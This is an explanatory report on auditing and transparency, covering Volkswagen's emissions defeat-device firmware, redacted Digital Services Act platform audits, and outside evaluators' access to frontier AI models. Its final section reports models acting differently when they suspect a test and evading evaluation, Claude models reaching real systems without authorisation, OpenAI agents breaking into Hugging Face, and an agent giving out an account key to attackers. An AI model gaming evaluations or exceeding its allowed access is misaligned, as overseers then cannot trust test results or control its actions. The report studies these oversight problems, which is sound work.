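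Section 1201 probably did not delay the discovery by much. It did not stop anyone from measuring exhaust, which is how the problem came to light. It also has an exception for government investigations, as the National Law Review notes, so EPA and CARB did not need the Librarian's permission to examine the code. No researcher seems to have reported that the law blocked an investigation of Volkswagen's software. That is only weak evidence, because people who fear a lawsuit may never start investigating. EFF is right that the law made such work risky, but before 2014 hardly anyone outside the industry had a reason to look inside these particular engines.

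### What the firmware contained

Contag and colleagues, who published their analysis in 2017, got the code without Volkswagen's cooperation. They collected 926 copies of firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit. Many came from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and others from enthusiasts who retune engines. The enthusiasts also traded documents from Bosch, the control unit's maker, that described the software block by block. The researchers could not be sure that every leaked file was authentic, but they checked the key parts of the documents against the code.

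One block of the software calculated what Bosch's documents called the "acoustic condition". If the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software treated the car as if it might be on a test and kept the emission controls in their clean mode. It then tracked the distance travelled over time. Every car that takes a given test covers the same distance by the same minute, so each test has its own curve. A driver who joins a motorway straight from home soon covers more distance than the curve, and one who sits in traffic covers less. The software stored up to seven curves, each with a margin for error, and switched to the settings for normal driving once the car had strayed outside all of them. If a driver happened to follow one of the curves, the car would stay in its clean mode, so the mistake would not expose Volkswagen.

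The dirtier settings saved fuel and reduced wear on the particle filter. Cleaning out a NOx trap uses extra fuel. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company was required to make it last 120,000.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched the firmware for this kind of curve-matching, and it flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 copies. In 268 of these, the acoustic condition could affect how much exhaust gas went back into the engine, and the researchers confirmed that it did in 247. They used whatever firmware they could find, so their figures do not show what share of Volkswagen's cars had a defeat device.

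Four copies of the software, apparently released on 3 December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen was therefore refining the device while CARB was investigating it.

The researchers also examined the Fiat 500X. Its manufacturer had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. The firmware contained none of Volkswagen's curves, but it cleaned the NOx trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. The researchers found this timer by hand because their program could recognise only curves.

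Reading code is therefore most useful to people who already suspect something and know roughly what to look for. Bosch's documents described the test-matching curves from May 2007. It is unclear when enthusiasts first obtained them, but few readers would have connected a label about acoustics with NOx.

### Europe had measurements but seldom acted on them

More than 8 million of the affected Volkswagens were in Europe, where the company defended itself more boldly than in the United States. Its witnesses told a committee of British MPs that EU rules neither required manufacturers to "declare software" nor forbade a car to recognise a test. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation was not part of the emission controls. Muncrief and colleagues point out that recirculation was the main way European diesels of that generation limited NOx, so Volkswagen's reading would have left the ban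 with little effect.

The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models under real driving conditions. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Most manufacturers did not deny that their software cut back the emission controls, but argued that the law allowed it, usually to protect the engine.

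A European Parliament committee of inquiry found in 2017 that the Commission's own scientists had measured the gap between laboratory and road emissions years before the scandal. It also found that neither the Commission nor national authorities had looked for defeat devices before September 2015. European officials thus had much the same kind of evidence as CARB but did not pursue it.

The Court of Justice has since narrowed the exception that manufacturers relied on, so a defeat device is lawful only if it prevents an immediate risk of damage or accident. ICCT reminded regulators of this in its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) because many older diesels were still emitting large amounts of NOx on the road almost eight years after the scandal broke.

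### Outside checks under the 2018 regulation

Since September 2017, new types of car sold in the EU have had to pass a test on ordinary roads, using portable instruments like those used in California, as well as the laboratory test. The EU rewrote its approval rules in 2018, with effect from September 2020. Under the regulation, as amended by the European Union (2024), each member state must test vehicles already on the market, carrying out one test a year for every 40,000 new registrations, with a minimum of five. A country with two million new registrations must therefore carry out 50 tests, only ten of which have to cover emissions. Inspectors can demand access to software and algorithms.

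The Commission runs its own tests as well. It can test production cars or, with the owners' consent, cars already on the road. If it hires a laboratory, it must not use the one that did the original approval test. It has to publish its findings and name the manufacturer.

Outside groups can get the data they need to repeat an approval test, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/163* (2022) lists the data. Manufacturers must provide the extended documentation packages, including the descriptions of auxiliary emission strategies, free of charge. To qualify, a group must be a non-profit, non-governmental body established in the EU, with no role in making or approving vehicles. It must also use an accredited laboratory and promise to keep the manufacturer's information confidential. West Virginia University, an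 American state university, would not have qualified, but it could still have rented the cars and tested them on the road.

The rules are less clear about what a group may publish. Qualified groups are expected to publish test results, and the Commission must build a public website for them. But the promise of confidentiality covers the documents that might explain a bad result. So a group could probably report that a car exceeded the limit on a cold morning, but perhaps not which strategy was responsible.

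The regulation also requires a vehicle's compliance to be judged only on tests done by or for public authorities, so an outside group can prompt an official test but cannot replace it with its own. Transport & Environment's *EU rows back on third-party testing of vehicle emissions* had made a similar complaint about an earlier package of road-test rules, under which technical laboratories were the only third parties whose tests could trigger action.

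There seems to be no public count of how often outside groups have used their right to manufacturers' data, but they have tested cars without it. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls through driving tests alone, and applies it to two Mercedes C-Class cars. The German campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe alleged excessive emissions from the Fiat 500X on the basis of its laboratory tests. It also went to court over Volkswagen's approvals, and in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that environmental associations must be able to challenge a car's approval. A group can therefore sue if an authority ignores good evidence, although a lawsuit can take years.

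Later rules make road-test results easier to interpret. The European Commission's draft *Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022) required cars to have an indicator that shows when an auxiliary strategy is running. Testers can read the indicator with an ordinary diagnostic tool and look up the strategy in a shorter "formal" documentation package open to qualified outsiders. The draft also required the Commission to publish a yearly list of strategies that authorities had rejected. The EU adopted the amendment in 2023, with a timetable that made the indicator compulsory for all new cars from January 2026.

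From July 2026, European Union member states had to publish the data in each vehicle's certificate of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle matches the approved type. The Euro 7 regulation requires new types of car to meet its emission rules from 29 November 2026. Euro 7 relies on the 2018 system of approvals and checks, so the limits on outside groups remain.

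### Fraud, a predictable test and secret files

Volkswagen left the software out of its American filing, so EPA did not know about it. No confidentiality carve-out protected this fact, the most important in the case, and publishing the whole filing would not have revealed it. An auditor who relied on the company's documents would have been deceived just as EPA was. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

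The predictable test was a more important weakness than secrecy, because Volkswagen's software relied on the company knowing the test in advance. The West Virginia team defeated the software by driving normally, and CARB by repeating part of the laboratory cycle. Within days of its notice to Volkswagen, EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It declined to say what the tests would be, because here the auditor needed to keep them secret from the company. Manufacturers still need a published test to design for, but regulators can add unannounced ones to see whether the car behaves the same way in other conditions.

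Secrecy probably did some harm after the West Virginia team found the discrepancy. Exhaust measurements cannot show whether high emissions come from a fault, a lawful exception or a cheat. Volkswagen offered excuses for nearly 16 months after the team submitted its report, and outside experts could not easily check them against the code. The later firmware analysis suggests that skilled researchers could have checked them. But EPA had the power to demand technical details throughout, so the agencies' slowness to suspect fraud may have caused as much of the delay as the locks on the software.

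Lawful exceptions mattered more in Europe because so many manufacturers claimed them. From 2016 the documents that could support or undermine those claims were in confidential packages, which outside groups had no clear right to see until 2022. Earlier access would have helped critics argue that particular exceptions were unjustified, but it might not have changed much, because the authorities already had the power to investigate and mostly accepted the manufacturers' explanations. The new indicator lets a tester see, without reading any code, when a strategy switches on, but only if the manufacturer has declared the strategy and programmed the indicator honestly.

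## Publishing what auditors find: online platforms

An outsider can measure a car's exhaust without the manufacturer's help, but only Facebook can count the posts it removed last month and explain why it removed them. People outside an online platform therefore depend on what the company and its auditors publish. In the United States, the public got heavily redacted copies of audits written for a regulator. The European Union has since required the largest platforms to publish their audits every year, but lets them initially decide what to redact.

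### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers. The FTC could read the full assessments. Everyone else had to request copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and those copies had commercial information removed.

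The assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC released the assessment in April 2018, a month after the scandal broke, and readers could see the favourable conclusion but little of the testing behind it.

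At least one redaction was material. In the first assessment, in 2013, PricewaterhouseCoopers examined two phone makers with access to Facebook users' data and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether they followed its rules. The copy the FTC released in June 2018 omitted this finding. The public learned of it that November, from a letter Facebook had sent to Senator Ron Wyden. The FTC had had the full assessment for five years, so secrecy cannot explain why the agency did not act. But privacy groups did not know about the weakness, so they could not press the agency about it.

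In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter terms. The FTC must now approve the assessor, who may no longer rely mainly on assertions by Facebook's management. The new terms addressed weak testing but did not give the public a right to the results.

### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these services goes through the same steps every year:

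1. **Risk assessment.** The company assesses "systemic risks" from its service, such as illegal content, harm to children and damage to elections. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to affect those risks.
2. **Mitigation.** It takes measures against the risks it has found.
3. **Audit.** It hires and pays an outside organisation to check whether it complies with the Act.
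4. **Implementation report.** It has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify any that it rejects.
5. **Publication.** Within three months of receiving the audit report, it publishes that report together with the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and the implementation report.

Article 37 of the Act governs the audit. The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but this duty must not impair the audit or the Act's rules on transparency and enforcement. A platform therefore cannot withhold a file from its auditor on the grounds that it contains a trade secret. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and no auditor may serve the same company for more than ten years in a row.

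Article 42(5) governs what the public sees. A platform may remove text from a published report if it considers that publication might:

- disclose confidential information about the company or its users;
- cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service;
- undermine public security; or
- harm users.

A platform that removes material from its published audit report must send the complete report to the European Commission and to the national regulator where it is established, with its reasons for each removal. The authorities can object only after the platform has decided what to remove.

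The European Commission interpreted the broad word "might" narrowly in guidance issued in November 2024. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. A platform must justify each redaction separately and cannot claim confidentiality for a whole report. It should black out text rather than silently remove it. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act.

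One weakness of the guidance is that a platform may, where "absolutely necessary", paraphrase confidential text instead of blacking it out. Unless the platform marks the paraphrase, readers cannot tell that confidential text was removed.

### Three rounds of reports

The first reports appeared between 22 November and 4 December 2024, when 19 of the 25 services then covered by these rules published risk assessments. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, found blacked-out text in the assessments from TikTok and X. Most of the others seemed complete, or at least had no marked omissions. Most of the assessments covered a period that had ended in August 2023, more than a year earlier. The Commission then made clear that platforms had to publish the current year's assessment too.

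KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the auditors' opinions in the first two rounds. KPMG audits some platforms, so it has an interest in how people judge these audits, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
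| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the detailed ones because a single failure can make an overall opinion negative. They are also hard to compare. In the second round, X received no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX owed their first audits but had published none by December 2025.

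The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Most companies now measured their child protection against the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, and Snapchat had added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub published both its argument and the auditor's rejection, so readers could compare them. No one seems to have compared yet how much text companies removed in this round.

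### What X removed

X's reports show how much the effect of a redaction depends on what it hides. FTI's 2024 *Independent Audit* of X is marked "confidential" on its cover, although X published it. X's response, the *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), is also public, under the heading "Legally Privileged and Confidential". The label therefore doesn't show what a company needs to hide.

The gaps in X's 2025 risk assessment are more serious. A sentence in X (2025) should state what share of the company's enforcement was against spam and manipulation, but the figure is missing. Writing in *DSA News*, a newsletter by a critic of X's content moderation, Kogon identifies several larger gaps. The table lists these alongside the omissions in the opening sections of the 2024 audit.

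| Document and section | Type of material missing | What a reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 audit, general information | Name and email address of one X employee | Nothing needed to judge the findings |
| 2024 audit, auditing organisation | Names and email addresses of ten auditors | A way to check their experience |
| 2024 audit, auditing organisation | Documents proving FTI's qualifications | The same; FTI offers them confidentially on written request |
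| 2024 audit, first 20 findings | Nothing visible | – |
| 2025 assessment, risk environment | Share of enforcement directed at spam and manipulation | The scale of the problem and of X's response |
| 2025 assessment, public health | Figures on misinformation | Evidence of whether X's measures worked |
| 2025 assessment, further mitigations | Large parts of two pages | What else X was considering |

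The omissions from the audit mostly protect people's privacy. The omissions from the risk assessment matter because it concludes that X's controls reduce most risks to low or medium, and readers need the omitted figures to check that.

X's 2025 report still gives its average number of monthly users in the EU as more than 94 million, so Kogon goes too far in writing that X hid all its quantitative data. But X used to publish the kind of figure it now removes. Its *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) states that posts with restricted visibility reached 81 percent fewer people on average, and that a new setting had cut spam in private messages by 70 percent. A separate X report from 2024 gave the number of items that people in the EU had reported and how many X had acted on. X may have had a good reason to remove the newer figures,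 since spammers, for example, might learn from exact detection rates. It had to give its reasons to the Commission, but the public has not seen them.

### Too vague to redact?

Albert offers two explanations for why there are few redactions elsewhere. The companies may have chosen to be open, or their reports may have been too superficial to contain anything worth hiding.

The second explanation has good support. *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) found that the companies' assessments added little, if anything, to their published policies and terms of service. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) compared several reports and found that Facebook had scored 122 separate risks but concentrated on users who broke its rules, and barely mentioned excessive use, lost sleep or the spread of divisive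 posts. Instagram's report was almost word for word the same, despite its younger users. Google listed 40 risks but included no table showing how serious each one was on YouTube.

Google's auditor, the accounting firm EY, could see more than the public but still could not reproduce the company's risk scores. EY told Google to document its reasoning well enough for an auditor to repeat the scoring. Publishing every internal document would therefore not have let outsiders check the scores either.

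*From First to Second Iteration*, a review of the second round by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy (2026), allows a rough test of whether the companies that redacted their reports were the least informative. The groups rated reports from five companies on how they handled risks to elections and public debate. On one of the four criteria, whether outsiders could assess if a company's measures worked, X, TikTok, Google and LinkedIn all received "weak" and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, "very weak". Kogon had found redactions by X and TikTok, but none in the Facebook, LinkedIn and Google reports he sampled. By this rating, the reports without redactions were therefore no easier to check. The two groups also praised X for covering a wider range of risks than most.

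These ratings come from two campaigning groups and cover one subject, and X might have scored better if it had left its figures in. But all five companies failed to provide the same basic evidence, such as measurements from before and after a change, or a comparison with other possible measures. The groups saw no substantive progress since the first round.

The regulators are partly at fault. The Commission and the board of national regulators published a joint report on the first round that listed common risks and measures, but they declined to say what a good assessment should contain. A company therefore breaks no clear standard by writing in generalities, and it may invite an investigation if it discloses a serious problem in detail. Stricter limits on redaction would not change that incentive to be vague.

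Some reports that look complete may also contain unmarked redactions. Albert noted in 2024 that nobody outside the companies and the authorities could tell whether the public and confidential versions matched. The Commission has both versions and could publish a list of the reports that differ.

### What the audits added

Scott judged the audits more useful on average than the risk assessments, mainly because auditors had to go through the Act one obligation at a time. This produced specific findings. Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended over illegal content. TikTok had not clearly explained how users could change what its algorithm recommended. Apple had been slow in early 2024 to remove apps that failed its own verification process. The companies promised to fix the problems.

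FTI's audit of X is similarly detailed. FTI found that X appeared to enforce its rules differently for accounts with many followers or "verified" status. It also reported that it could not gather enough evidence to decide whether X handled users' reports of illegal content promptly and fairly. Readers learn more from this than from a confident paragraph in a risk assessment. But FTI also left out any obligation on which it had too little evidence to reach a view, so readers have to compare its list with the Act to see what is missing.

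In the second round of audits, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly notify people of decisions about content they had reported and explain how to appeal. KPMG counted negative opinions on this duty in 43 percent of reports. A user could have noticed that a message never came, but only someone with access to the company's records could tell how often that happened.

The audits still have weaknesses that publication rules would not fix. Most platforms hired KPMG, Deloitte or EY, and many of these auditors already had relationships with the platforms. Scott found that auditors relied almost entirely on the platforms' internal processes, and that the reports did not explain how auditors had gathered information or whether anyone had resisted their requests.

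Auditors also tended not to assess duties that the Commission was already investigating. Facebook's auditor declined to assess most of the company's duties on systemic risk for this reason in the first round, and auditors did the same for several services in the second. An auditor may reasonably hesitate to contradict a regulator that has stronger powers and an open case. But investigations can take years, and in the meantime the public gets no independent opinion on the subjects that worried the Commission most.

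### Asking the Commission for the full report

On 14 September 2023 X sent the Commission its first risk assessment. Less than two weeks later, a journalist asked for a copy. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X. It refused the journalist again in June 2024, presuming that releasing any part of the assessment would harm both X and the investigation. It had not examined the assessment passage by passage. The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot overrule them.

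X published a redacted version of the report on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed and more than 14 months after the Commission received it. The journalist objected that "key parts" were missing, so the European Ombudsman kept the case open. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) told the Commission to examine the report individually, including the passages X had removed, and to release as much as possible.

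The European Commission rejected the recommendation. It argued that releasing a report before the platform published it would bypass the Act's timetable and could deprive the platform of its right to redact. If X failed to answer a consultation, officials would have to decide themselves which passages were sensitive. The Commission also described the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance as a private interest.

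In May 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* found maladministration. It points out that officials must always judge a document for themselves, whether or not the company replies. If a company's silence were enough to prevent disclosure, no institution could ever release a document that someone else had written. The Ombudsman also held that the public has an interest in knowing about risks such as identity theft, sexual violence and abuses of children's rights.

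The Ombudsman has the better argument, because the same access law applies to the European Medicines Agency, which examines drug companies' confidentiality claims passage by passage. The European Commission's best point, which it made in March 2025, is that early release could discourage platforms from putting some information in their reports. The Ombudsman replied that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't, but the Commission can only punish omissions it notices. The risk of omissions is a reason to protect particular passages or to wait for the publication date, but not to presume that a whole report is secret after a redacted version has come out.

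The journalist's complaint is also the clearest known challenge to a platform's redactions, but it has not led to the release of any redacted text. Kogon reports that Follow the Money, an investigative news organisation, says it was also refused the full versions of X's 2023 and 2024 reports. The Commission told the Ombudsman in March 2025 that it checks whether redactions stay within the four grounds. It later said it had not contested X's redactions. It may have found them all justified, but it has never shared its assessment, and the Ombudsman could not review it.

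The Commission's internal rules now apply the presumption of secrecy to documents in any procedure under the Digital Services Act. Two challenges to those rules were before the EU's General Court in November 2025, one brought by the environmental law group ClientEarth.

### Researchers' access and enforcement

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers another way to check what a platform says about itself. Those who qualify can access public data, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks or test whether a platform's measures against them work. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

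The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change such a request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way of meeting the researcher's need, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. A platform therefore has to persuade a regulator before it can withhold data from a researcher, but it can black out parts of a published report immediately, and any objection comes afterwards. The regulator can also compromise on a researcher's request by having sensitive data analysed in a secure setting.

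Auditors have been poor judges of whether platforms meet these duties. In 2024 FTI concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. Scott noticed that the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view the month before FTI finished. In the second round, no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on researchers' access, though KPMG notes that the auditors had done little testing and that some held back because of investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Secrecy had not hidden this problem, since researchers knew when X turned them away. Because X had to publish FTI's report, outsiders could also see that the auditor and the regulator disagreed.

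The fine on X was the first under the Act. According to KPMG, the Commission had by then sent 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations based on the answers. It had closed two others by accepting binding commitments. It has since fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. There seems to be no public case of the Commission penalising a platform for an unjustified redaction or ordering one to restore the text.

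## Setting evaluators' access to frontier AI models

European law entitles a platform's auditors to all relevant data, but evaluators of a frontier model mostly work with what the developer agrees to give them. The two sides have to settle which version of the model the evaluators may use, which documents and staff they may consult, and how long they have. These terms determine which of the developer's claims the evaluators can check and what information could leak if they are careless.

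### What each kind of access is good for

The public interface is the chat window or API that customers use. It is enough to check claims about the product, such as that it refuses to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators can leak little from it except a method of bypassing the safeguards. But a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge to help, and evaluators who wait for the public release will find a danger only after customers have the model.

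To learn whether a model *could* help with an attack, evaluators need a version without safeguards. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. If this version also fails at the task, the model is more likely to lack the capability. But anyone who steals the evaluators' login gets a model that will help with almost anything.

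Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The full text can show whether a model was unable to do a task or deliberately underperformed, and whether it treated the task as a possible test. Developers often hide this text from customers, partly because a competitor could train a copy of the model on a large collection of outputs.

Access to internal documents and staff can help evaluators check claims about a developer, such as whether its own safety tests were sound. But evaluators may also learn about training methods, release dates and incidents, and those who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Developers sometimes offer a statement instead. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI once attested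 to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is quick and reveals almost nothing confidential, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

The most sensitive item is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how Meta's complete LLaMA model ended up on a file-sharing network after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023. Evaluators seldom need their own copy of a model. To check whether it is hiding something, they may need to read or change its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, but a developer can allow this on its own servers.

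### Three access levels for the EU's code

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, matched to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

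| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions saved during training; helpful-only version; full reasoning; filters on or off | Further training on the evaluators' own data; the probability of each word the model produces; the filters' responses | Reading and changing activations; full access to the filters |
| Information | Standing instructions to the model; sensitive topics in its training data; safeguards and their performance; statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings used when the model runs | Full internal test reports; breakdown of training data; rules on employees' access |
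| Time | At least 20 working days | The same | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |

AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call "minimal information", gives evaluators much more than a customer gets. The researchers thought developers could offer AL2 immediately, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's internal methods on a model whose weights are not public. The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the code, based on what companies had made public, and the EU has not made them binding.

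A developer can mix levels of access, and more access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities the model assigns to words need fewer test runs for a precise estimate, which helps if they are short of time. But evaluators who can read every company document may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, that would be easier to find with access to the model's internals.

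### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and rated how much each type of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. The table shows about half of their matrix. A dash means they gave no rating.

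| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
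| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this access, not that an attack is likely, so it is a reason to protect the access but not necessarily to refuse it. Because companies disclose few incidents, the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. For every kind of harm except tampering, they list technical, procedural and contractual protections, such as work areas from which nobody can export files, staff screening, and logins that expire automatically.

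RUSI's report adopts the names AL1 to AL3 but does not always use them as Charnock and colleagues do. They include the model's full reasoning in AL1, while RUSI's report puts it in AL2. A contract that promised only "AL1 access" could therefore leave evaluators without the reasoning they expected, so the contract should list each item evaluators can access.

### A worked question: does the model behave because it suspects a test?

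A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators can no longer rule this out by asking questions and reading answers. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed passages in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages.

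To check whether a new model has the same problem, evaluators with AL1 access can run their tests and count how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested. But a count of zero wouldn't rule out suspicion, because the model may suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found unwritten suspicion at a rate of 6.5 percent, against 0.8 percent for written suspicion, so evaluators who read only the reasoning would have missed most of it.

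AL2 lets evaluators train the model further to draw out hidden behaviour, and measure small changes in how likely it is to give a bad answer. They still cannot see whether the model suspects it is being tested if it doesn't write that down. With AL3, they can look for this suspicion in the model's activations, suppress it and run the tests again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good results depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic did this with two of its models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

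In RUSI's matrix, looking at activations counts as reading the model's internals, which is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Suppressing the suspicion counts as changing the internals, which is rated high-risk for tampering, bypassing safeguards and access that continues after the work ends. Evaluators could avoid much of this risk by working on an isolated copy of the model on the developer's servers, with logins that expire when they finish. Tampering with that copy would not affect customers.

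Apollo suggests an even more limited form of access, in which a developer that has its own way of suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested would offer outsiders a version with the same control. The evaluators could then compare results with suppression on and off without handling the weights. They would have to trust that the control works, so they should also be able to inspect some activations.

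Apollo Research also asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Under this rule, nobody has to predict what every future test will require, but a developer that never ran a particular test wouldn't have to give outsiders the access needed to run it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it does this kind of testing, but some of its best evidence comes from the developers' own experiments.

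### Why developers set limits

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets or work out a model's design from its outputs. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may have no experience doing it, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

They also have to trust the evaluators' equipment. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models were being tested without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Nobody had stolen anything. RUSI's matrix covers only how people cause or worsen a risk, not harm that a model does on its own. A developer that gives evaluators a model without safeguards therefore needs to check their test environment as well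 as their honesty.

### How much time evaluators get

The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, no developer seemed to have allowed more than 20 working days. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones or rerun ones that went wrong. If evaluators get more time, however, the developer may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

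Testing only the finished model can also come too late, however long the tests run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face at a much earlier stage of development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and during that time the risk depends partly on the company's own controls.

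Access before release has improved since January. In the spring METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR's inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack lasted only six days and was unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In November Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such work be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

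### Keeping secrets while evaluators work

GovAI argues that embedding evaluators in a company allows both deeper access and tighter security, because the evaluators use the company's computers, its files stay on its network, and it knows who they are.

Evaluators who keep confidential material on their own systems need to limit which of their staff can see it. In February 2026 METR described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only one project team may see. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal code name such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns staff that even denying they have access to a model can reveal information. Staff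 also keep a log of slips and near misses.

A month after METR published this description, attackers got into a server that one of its researchers had set up outside METR's own systems, where a bug in an app had silently turned off the login check. The attackers asked an AI agent running on the server for the key to METR's account with a model developer, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first because it was used to heavy traffic and had received the credits free. The key worked only for public models because the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

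In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished data readable through its website, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been in the database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same part of the site, but METR (2026) found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private.

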